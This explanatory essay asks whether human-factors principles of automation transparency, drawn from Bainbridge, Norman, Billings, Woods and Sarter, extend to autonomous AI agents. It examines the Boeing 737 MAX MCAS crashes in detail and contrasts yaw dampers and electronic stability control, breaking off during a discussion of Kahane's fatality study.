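# Should human-factors principles for automation transparency apply to AI systems that act autonomously?

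## What is automation transparency, and why did engineers come to ask for it?

Automation transparency is the degree to which a machine lets its supervisor see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Human-factors engineers, who study how people and equipment work together, began asking for it in control rooms and cockpits in the 1980s. Several writers have extended the demand to AI since two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. In both crashes, a system left out of the pilots' manuals kept pushing the plane's nose down.

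The demand for transparency comes from supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight. They enter a route and an altitude, then watch as the autopilot holds them. The person supervising is the operator, whether that is a pilot, a controller in a power station or the user of an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, makes a plan and carries it out through software tools or machines. Someone who asks an agent to work through a backlog of invoices and checks on it now and then is also supervising, though they probably don't think of it that way.

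Some engineers see little new in this. In *Enough Fluff*, a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kaliardos (2022) argues that the basic principles of human-automation interaction have not changed, and complains that people discuss operators' trust as if the subject were new with AI. Those principles come mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and Kaliardos was writing about aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

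The best-known statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers who think the operator is unreliable would like to remove that person from the system, but they also make errors and cannot automate everything. The operator is left with the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.

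Human operators are left to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move an output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic process may have become a novice again. And because people take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than usual.

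Knowledge fades too. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they forget what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it. They also need to understand the plant's current state, which takes time. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds has very little information to act on. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

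Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to monitor the source for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

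The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is hard to see how it could reliably assess them.

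Two of the paper's remedies bear directly on transparency. First, automatic systems "should fail obviously", because automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until correction is no longer possible. Second, if a person has to follow the machine's decisions in detail, the machine must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Transparency may therefore reduce performance, and the loss grows with the speed of the machine. Transparency also doesn't remove the need for training. The most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

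### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

Norman (1989) agreed that these problems occur but blamed them on poor feedback to the people in charge rather than too much automation. He made this argument in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper written for a Royal Society meeting and due to appear in the society's journal in 1990.

The main example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The loss would normally have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated for the growing fault until it reached the limit of what it could do. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, severely damaged. The autopilot had been making an opaque correction, which is an automatic change to a person's action or its result that the person does not learn of or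 cannot explain.

A second crew was luckier. The flight engineer noticed the fuel level falling in a tank that should not have been feeding any engine, and the captain sent him back to look at the wing. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll, because a leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance and the autopilot had been holding it level.

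Norman then imagines a captain handing control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's perspective, both are automation. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably mention it, and somebody would start looking for the reason. The autopilot doesn't provide the running commentary that a good crew does.

The paper also describes a crash that involved no automation, to show that automation is not the essential factor. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground while landing on Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly dead of a heart attack, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered callouts. The case supports the claim about feedback, but it also weakens the thought experiment a little, because it shows that human colleagues can fail to communicate too.

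Norman argues that designers leave out feedback because the equipment works without it. An engineer who has to build a device that holds an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. Feedback matters only because devices fail and unexpected things happen, and a specification for normal operation doesn't cover those cases. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot flag an unusual amount of wheel correction, but in 1989 nobody knew how to solve the general problem of flagging anomalies that no one had foreseen.

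Feedback also addresses only part of the earlier complaint. It can keep operators up to date with the state of the machine, but it cannot restore manual skills they no longer practise or keep them attentive for much longer than half an hour.

### What pilots asked, and what they should get

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners to replace many of its dials with computer screens. The pilots were generally enthusiastic, but they had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight.

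Researchers have returned ever since to three questions associated with that work: what is the automation doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added remarks from their own research with pilots and instructors, including "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" The trade publication FlightGlobal relayed aircrew folklore that "what's it doing now?" had become the most common remark between pilots in the new cockpits.

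Accident rates, meanwhile, were steady or falling, but Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, found two opposite trends beneath the averages. Devices that warn pilots of approaching ground, which entered airliners in 1975, had sharply cut the number of crashes in which crews flew sound aircraft into terrain. But a newer class of accident came from the interaction between crews and automation. At Detroit and Dallas, crews apparently skipped their checks of the aircraft's configuration before take-off, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work. At Bangalore, the automation of an Airbus A320 worked as designed but was set to a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. The US airlines' association had begun to doubt that the maximum available automation was always appropriate.

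Billings replied with a set of principles for what the memorandum calls human-centred automation:

- The human operator must be in command.
- To command effectively, the operator must be involved, either by controlling the aircraft directly or by managing the people and machines that do.
- To be involved, the operator must be informed, through a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
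- The operator must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, and in ways nobody predicted.
- The automation must be predictable, so that a departure from normal behaviour stands out.
- The automation must also monitor the operator, since people fail as well.
- Each must know what the other intends. A monitor that does not know the aim cannot recognise a mistake.

Everything on the list depends on its first line, which Billings treats as an axiom. That is reasonable in aviation, because US regulations give the pilot in command responsibility for the flight and almost unlimited authority over it. Billings derived the rest from that premise and from accident reports, and no experiment supports the list as a whole. A later book by Billings attributed the problems to the complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity of aircraft automation. A better display reduces the opacity but does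 much less about the other three.

### The words engineers use

A mode is a state of the automation in which an input has a different effect than it does in other states. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. You press the VCR button and start a film. When the telephone rings, you press mute, but nothing happens, because the remote is still set to control the VCR and mute works only when it is set to control the television. Nothing on the remote shows which device it is set to control, so you have to remember which device button you pressed last.

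An automation surprise happens when a machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Degani had one on a highway. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control, which had no indicator to remind him. On his exit ramp, he lifted his foot to let the car slow down. The cruise control took over again just below 40, and the car lurched forward into a junction, which was empty.

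Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could have been surprised this way, because the switches sat in the same position whether the cruise control was merely on or was waiting to resume. Woods and Sarter judged the risk of such surprises greatest when the machine acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and the feedback is weak.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. For example, a driver sees a ball roll into the road, realises that children are playing nearby, and expects one to run out after it.

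The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. In parking, for example, a rear camera gathers information, a beeper interprets the distance, a guide line on the screen proposes a path, and a self-parking system turns the wheel. Kaliardos warns against reducing all this to a single number. The car industry's standard scale has six levels, but he counts 24 separate states in even the small set of driving functions behind it, without counting their combinations.

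Complacency is checking a machine less often than its real error rate warrants, as when a driver stops glancing over the shoulder because the blind-spot light has been right all year. Norman treated complacency as the central problem in a later essay that discussed self-driving cars, arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete because the people supervising it become complacent. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, as when a driver sees a "road closed" sign but follows the satnav past it.

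### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, combines these ideas in a model for robots and software agents. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning, and it sorts what the interface should provide into three levels.

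Suppose a driverless supply vehicle leaves its planned road. At level 1, the display shows the vehicle's goals and actions: where it is, where it is heading, and that it intends to take a track along the river. Level 2 adds the reasons. The map data list the bridge ahead as closed, and the load is too heavy for the other crossing. Level 3 adds the projected outcome and its uncertainty. The vehicle is expected to arrive twenty minutes late, but the estimate is rough because nobody has surveyed the track since the rain. With level 1 alone, the operator cannot tell whether the detour is sensible or a fault. With the reasons, an operator who knows that the bridge reopened this morning can catch the error. The projection helps the operator decide whether stepping in is worthwhile.

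The levels correspond closely to the pilots' three questions, with an explicit place for uncertainty. Not all of them need to be present. An operator in a hurry may manage with the proposed action and the likely outcome, and look at the reasons later.

Chen and colleagues caution that more information means more reading, and so more work for the operator unless the display is well designed. Their goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the machine is, so that people use it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A clear view of an unreliable machine should therefore lower trust, not raise it. Whether transparent displays produce calibrated trust has to be tested by experiment.

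### Showing, alerting and overriding

Transparency is easily confused with alerts and overrides. An alert is a signal that calls for the operator's attention, unlike a display that is merely available. An override is an action the operator takes to stop or reverse the machine and keep it from acting again.

Displaying information does not alert people to it. In the fuel-leak flight, the autopilot turned the control wheel in plain view of all three crew members, but none of them noticed until after the flight engineer had raised the question of the fuel. Norman later took part in an informal rerun in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel's movement, despite having read the report of the original incident. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish observability, which concerns the mental work needed to interpret data, from the mere availability of that data. They judge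 a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for.

Alerts have weaknesses too. A simple alarm sounds when a value crosses a threshold, and designers often set the threshold so that the alarm sounds too early and becomes a nuisance, or too late, when the aircraft is already close to its limits. An alarm for every automatic adjustment would sound so often that crews would want to silence it. Woods and Sarter ask for more graduated signals that show when the automation is having difficulty or nearing the limit of its authority, meaning the largest effect it can have without the operator's consent. Even a well-timed alert only gets people to look. They still need information they can understand and, as the Detroit and Dallas crashes showed, a way to find out that the alert itself has failed.

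Neither of these gives the operator any power over the machine. Woods and Sarter write that insight into a machine's reasoning is "only one side of the coin", because operators who can see what is wrong with its solution may still have no way to influence it except by taking over by hand. Conversely, a switch that disconnects the autopilot is little help to a crew with no reason to use it, which was roughly the situation over the Pacific in 1985. Some controls only look like overrides. Pressing the gas pedal raised the speed of Degani's car but left the cruise control engaged, whereas pressing the brake would have disengaged it until the driver pressed "resume".

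More recent writing on AI makes a similar distinction. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve articles on safety-critical systems and concluded that transparency lets operators understand a system, while oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene and reverse its decisions. They name three aims for designers: observability, predictability and directability. Predictability, which Billings also asked for, means that the system behaves regularly enough for an operator to notice a departure. Directability means that the operator can steer the machine while it works.

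An off switch provides very little directability because it only lets a person choose between fully automatic and fully manual control. Woods and Sarter consider this a poor way to share a task, since the person tends to receive the whole problem when the situation is already deteriorating, and without the machine's help. A pilot who objects to one leg of a computed route should be able to change that leg and leave the rest of the flying to the automation.

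## What happened when a hidden system kept correcting pilots?

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that few of the aircraft's pilots had heard of before the first crash. The failure to tell pilots about MCAS does not fully explain the crashes. On the flight just before the first crash, another crew that knew nothing of MCAS met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. The second crash came four months after the regulator had described the fault and the remedy to airlines.

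### Why Boeing added MCAS, and how it worked

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing a new aircraft. The engines were too big to hang beneath the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what followed. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, and they are harsh on both Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

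Because of the new engine position, the 737 MAX tended to raise its nose further when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, whereas the FAA requires a smooth transition. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found them unsatisfactory and turned to software.

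MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it flies steadily without a constant push or pull on the column. They do this with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning a trim wheel by hand. The column moves a separate surface, the elevator. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevator may be too weak to counteract it.

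The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described the conditions that triggered MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The pilots had to be flying by hand, with the wing flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed. MCAS then pushed the nose down, and moved the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if they did so and the angle reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

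That rule makes sense if the angle of attack really is high, because the plane could still stall. But if a false reading stays high, the system repeats the correction every time the pilot undoes it.

One bad sensor was enough to produce such a reading. Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

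In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation rather than to the total, so with a stuck sensor, MCAS could move the stabiliser another 2.5 degrees each time the pilots pressed and released their trim switches.

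### Three flights

On the flight before the first crash, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesian investigators found that a repair firm had miscalibrated the left sensor while refurbishing it and that the airline's mechanic had not caught the error after installing it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

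As the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the entire flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds, and they trimmed it back. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

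The captain then used the two cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. When he reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and left it off. The crew ran three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a third warning light. The NTSB's account of that conversation includes nothing about the stabiliser.

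Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with the same aircraft and fault but a different crew. The stick shaker started at take-off again. The first officer asked a controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and about five seconds later it moved again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps, the nose-down movements resumed, occurring more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

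On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that revised the flight manual. The directive described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, such as repeated nose-down trimming and growing forces on the column, and instructed pilots to perform the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser and leave the switches set to cutout for the rest of the flight. It did not name MCAS, as Aviation Week noted in *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Three days later, Boeing sent airlines a message with technical details of MCAS.

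Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general caution light came on. After the crew raised the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed part of the way back. Five seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down again. The captain fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still nose-heavy from the first.

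The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the recorder data, used them. With the motor off, they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They tried to trim by hand, but the air loads on the badly trimmed aircraft made the wheel hard to turn, so they switched the motor back on. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

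Investigators have disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crews. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). Ethiopian investigators said the probable cause of the Ethiopian crash was the repeated MCAS inputs set off by the false reading. The NTSB contested their final report two days after its release in December 2022, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The flight-tracking company Flightradar24 pointed out that the Ethiopian report does not address crew actions or human factors.

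### What the crews did not know

The two Lion Air flights are unusually comparable because they involved the same aircraft, the same fault and crews who were equally unaware of MCAS. Ignorance of MCAS therefore cannot fully explain the crash of flight 610, since the earlier crew survived without knowing what was moving the stabiliser. They needed only to notice that it was moving and remember that a switch could stop it.

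Boeing made roughly this argument for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told the House committee that the company wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft, rather than educate them about the details of its systems. The principle has some merit, because the runaway stabiliser procedure works the same way whatever caused the runaway, and a manual that explains everything may make the important information harder to find.

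But the crew of flight 610 needed to know that MCAS could not act while the flaps were out. The extended flaps protected them for almost two minutes, but without this information, they retracted the flaps. In human-factors terms, the flap lever changed the automation's mode, but the pilots did not know that the mode existed.

It was also hard to tell a fault from normal operation. An older function, the Speed Trim System, moves the stabiliser automatically too. Indonesian investigators thought a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster. The trim wheel turned in plain view, much as the control wheel had in the fuel-leak flight, but the pilots could not tell from watching it whether the movement was wrong.

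One Lion Air crew's ignorance of MCAS may also have limited what the next crew could learn from the maintenance report. A captain who has never heard of MCAS can report the alerts, but he cannot easily tell an engineer that MCAS is causing the problem. This is an inference, since the NTSB did not examine why the captain reported what he did.

Boeing's internal records fit poorly with Muilenburg's explanation. In 2013, employees met to discuss the risk that emphasising MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A central aim of the programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to regulators and customers, and had called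 it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA such information but objected to how the company had presented it.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. His email called the system "completely transparent to the flight crew" and said it operated far outside normal flight. By "transparent", he meant that pilots would not notice it, which is almost the opposite of what the word means in automation transparency. An FAA official agreed that day without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

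The Ethiopian crash is harder to blame on the pilots' ignorance. The NTSB did not establish how much of the new guidance they had read, but the pilots discussed the right switches after the system had activated only twice. They apparently recognised the kind of failure they were facing, but that did not prevent the crash.

A fuller explanation of MCAS might still have helped them. If they had known that it would activate again five seconds after each trim input, they would have had a strong reason to restore the trim completely before cutting out the motor. They would also have understood the danger of switching the motor back on for two brief inputs. Nobody can say whether this would have saved them in the time they had.

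### Too many alerts, with one missing

In both accidents, the false angle of attack affected several systems at once, and each gave the crew its own warning. The stick shaker warned of a stall that was not happening, and two other alerts showed that the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each warning needed attention, but none identified the sensor as the common cause or showed that the stabiliser was the most urgent problem.

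The NTSB concluded that this combination did not prompt either accident crew to perform the runaway stabiliser procedure immediately. It compared the crashes with Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, whose crew had also failed to connect a series of messages with the right procedure. The NTSB cites earlier research in which competing alerts narrowed pilots' attention and led them to respond late or in the wrong order. The three 737 flights are consistent with that research, but they cannot show how the crews would have responded with fewer alerts.

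The "AOA Disagree" alert should have appeared but did not. It was meant to come on when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard on the MAX, but a 2015 software change made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, which fewer than 20 percent had.

Boeing discovered the fault in the alert in August 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020. By the time flight 610 crashed, Boeing had delivered an estimated 200 aircraft with the fault and had not told the airlines or the FAA. The manual Boeing produced for Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

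A working alert would have been most useful between flights. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the sensors differed throughout by twice the amount required to trigger the alert. The House committee argued that the alert could have led the crew, and then the maintenance staff, to the bad sensor before flight 610 took off. Boeing maintained that the missing alert did not reduce safety. During a flight, the alert would have added another message to a crowded display without showing what MCAS was doing.

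Critics sometimes mention another indicator, a dedicated MCAS light that Boeing sketched in November 2012 and later dropped. It would have come on when MCAS failed to activate. In both crashes, MCAS activated repeatedly, so the light would presumably have stayed off. Its value would have been in showing pilots the name "MCAS", which might have led them to ask what it was.

Boeing later explained that it had built this warning into the existing light for speed trim failures. In an internal email from 2014, an MCAS failure was rated minor if the crew received a warning and major if they did not. The sender also asked what the crew would do with the warning.

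### An override that took away the pilots' own trim

The pilots had two controls that could each partly override MCAS. The trim switches on the control wheel stopped MCAS and reversed what it had done, but it could act again after five seconds. The gas pedal in Degani's car was also only a temporary override. The cutout switches kept MCAS from acting again, but they could not undo the movement it had already made. They also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so the pilots had to turn the trim wheel by hand.

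The right sequence was therefore to trim the aircraft level with the electric switches before cutting out the motor. The earlier Lion Air crew had been countering the nose-down inputs when they cut out the motor, and they could manage with the wheel afterwards. The Ethiopian crew cut it out while the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they could not turn the wheel far enough. They could either keep trying to move the stabiliser by hand or restore power to the motor, which would also let MCAS move the stabiliser again.

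A slow response from the pilots made these problems worse. Indonesian investigators tested MCAS in a 737 MAX simulator and found that two activations with no response from the pilot made the column too heavy to move. The override therefore got harder to use while the crew was still working out that they needed it.

The cutout switches gave pilots the all-or-nothing choice that Woods and Sarter had criticised, and manual control was physically harder than usual when they took over. Better information would have helped pilots use the switches in the right order, but it would not have made the wheel easier to turn.

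### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might act when it should not. Following FAA guidance, its engineers used four assumptions about how pilots would respond:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This takes no exceptional skill or strength.
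- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. They are not absurd, and all three crews did re-trim, as Boeing expected. But re-trimming only restarted the five-second delay before the system could move the nose down again. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser from the continued nose-down movements and cut out the motor. Here the crews' responses differed from Boeing's assumptions and from each other.

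Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate MCAS would, and for as long. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. The engineers wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause, so they did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test therefore left out the stick shaker and the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, which the accident crews had to deal with at the same time as the stabiliser movement.

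FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about two simulator runs, both in a calm cockpit. One pilot, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and judged the outcome "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures that would normally destroy the aircraft. The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating, on the assumption that some pilots would react too slowly.

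This was one slow run during a demanding test manoeuvre, so it is weak evidence of how often airline pilots would take that long. It is still awkward for Boeing, because a company test pilot taking part in an MCAS assessment would presumably have known more about the system than any airline crew. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

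Little evidence supported the four-second figure. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and respond to failures.

Boeing's optimistic assumption that pilots would respond quickly also affected the design of MCAS. It led the company to rate unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating did not require backup features such as a second sensor, which helped to justify a design in which one broken part could activate the system.

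Several engineers came close to finding the problem. In December 2015, an engineer who also acted as a certification representative for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled to trim against repeated MCAS activations, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another said in answer to a similar question that it was not a safety issue, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Those at a review meeting that month saw no need for a redesign.

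The programme's chief project engineer later told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. At the FAA, separate groups had each received only part of the information about the system. So MCAS was opaque to the people responsible for approving it as well as to the pilots. The approvers' lack of understanding may have contributed more to the crashes than the pilots' did, because anyone who understood the whole design could have asked for a second sensor before any pilot needed to know about MCAS.

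The NTSB addressed seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed immediate and correct action by pilots, taking account of every alert that might appear, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same of manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners.
3. Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes.
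4. Develop methods, with industry and human-factors experts, for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the certification rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and show pilots what to deal with first.
7. Require such tools on airliners.

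The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to the FAA on 26 September and requested a reply within 90 days. A year later, Aviation Week reported that Boeing was changing the MAX's technical features and training to win approval for its return to service, which covers part of the first recommendation. The House committee had also introduced legislation on how far the FAA may rely on manufacturers for certification work. The recommendations on methods and diagnostic tools apply well beyond the MAX, so repairing that aircraft could not satisfy them.

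### A machine that needed less rescuing

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker, which is based on the Boeing 767. That version uses at least two sensors, acts once per activation and has limited power to push the nose down. Pilots can switch it off by pulling back on the control column, as most people would if the nose began to drop, but pulling back did not disable MCAS on the MAX.

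The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after Boeing redesigned the system. The new version compares readings from the two sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It activates only once per event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can offset with the column.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
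|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, with a comparison |
| Activations | Once per event | Repeated, five seconds after each pilot trim input | Once per event |
| Authority | Limited | 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | No more than the column can offset |

Even if pilots don't understand the system, these changes make it less likely to act on a false reading, and they leave a surprised crew with a smaller problem. The tanker shows that Boeing's engineers knew how to build these limits before the MAX entered service, although it is not a controlled comparison because it is a different aircraft with military crews.

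Boeing also gave pilots more information. Its chief engineer for commercial aircraft told the House committee in October 2019 that pilots wanted this and that Boeing would add it to the manuals. The MAX therefore returned with a weaker MCAS and better-informed crews at the same time, so its record since then cannot show which change mattered more. A better clue comes from the flight recorders. The sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so comparing them would have kept MCAS off on all three flights, whatever the crews knew. The pilots would still have had a rattling control column and two sets of instruments that disagreed.

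## Why do many automatic corrections work well although their users barely notice them?

Most drivers of recent cars are much safer because of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to slide, often without the driver noticing. Many aircraft also have systems that move the controls without asking the pilot, and most of these cause little trouble. So a correction is not dangerous merely because nobody sees it. The successful systems differ from the original MCAS mainly in how much they can do, how long they can do it, and what evidence they act on.

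### Yaw dampers

An aircraft yaws when its nose swings left or right. Jets with swept wings tend to weave. A gust pushes the nose to one side, one wing gains lift, the aircraft rolls, and then it swings back the other way. Pilots can counter this with the rudder pedals, but this is tiring and easy to mistime. A yaw damper senses the swing and moves the rudder against it. On the 737, the pedals stay still while this happens, so pilots don't feel the correction.

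According to a technical description from the FAA (2022), the yaw damper on the 737-300, an older model, uses an electrical signal to move a small piston. A linkage adds the piston's movement to the pilots' pedal input. A mechanical stop limits the yaw damper to three degrees of rudder. Because the stop is a physical part, it works even when a sensor or the electronics are wrong. The pilots can move the rudder much further.

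Lopez and Learmount reported in FlightGlobal that the FAA knew of about 70 yaw damper malfunctions on the 737. While investigating two fatal 737 crashes in the 1990s, the NTSB also learned of many flights on which a 737 had yawed or rolled without a command. Most of these events caused no damage or injuries. In one case the rudder moved beyond the yaw damper's normal limits, so a yaw damper working as designed could not fully explain the movement. These figures don't give a failure rate without a count of flights, but they fit the idea that a small correction usually does little harm when it goes wrong.

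### Stability control in cars

The evidence for stability control is much better. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made it compulsory on new light vehicles through its rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007).

Electronic stability control infers the driver's intended direction from the steering wheel and compares it with how fast the car is turning and how far it is slipping sideways. If the rear slides outwards in a left-hand bend and the car is about to spin, the system brakes the front right wheel, which twists the car back to the right. If the front slides wide instead, it brakes the rear left wheel, which makes the car turn more tightly. It may also reduce engine power. The correction ends once the car is going where the driver is steering.

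*Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) gives the best official estimate of how much the system reduces deaths. The study used 59 car models and 54 light truck and van models that were first sold without stability control and later with it. For each model, Kahane compared the number of fatal crashes that the system might prevent with the number in which it could have made little difference, such as those in which another vehicle struck a stationary car.

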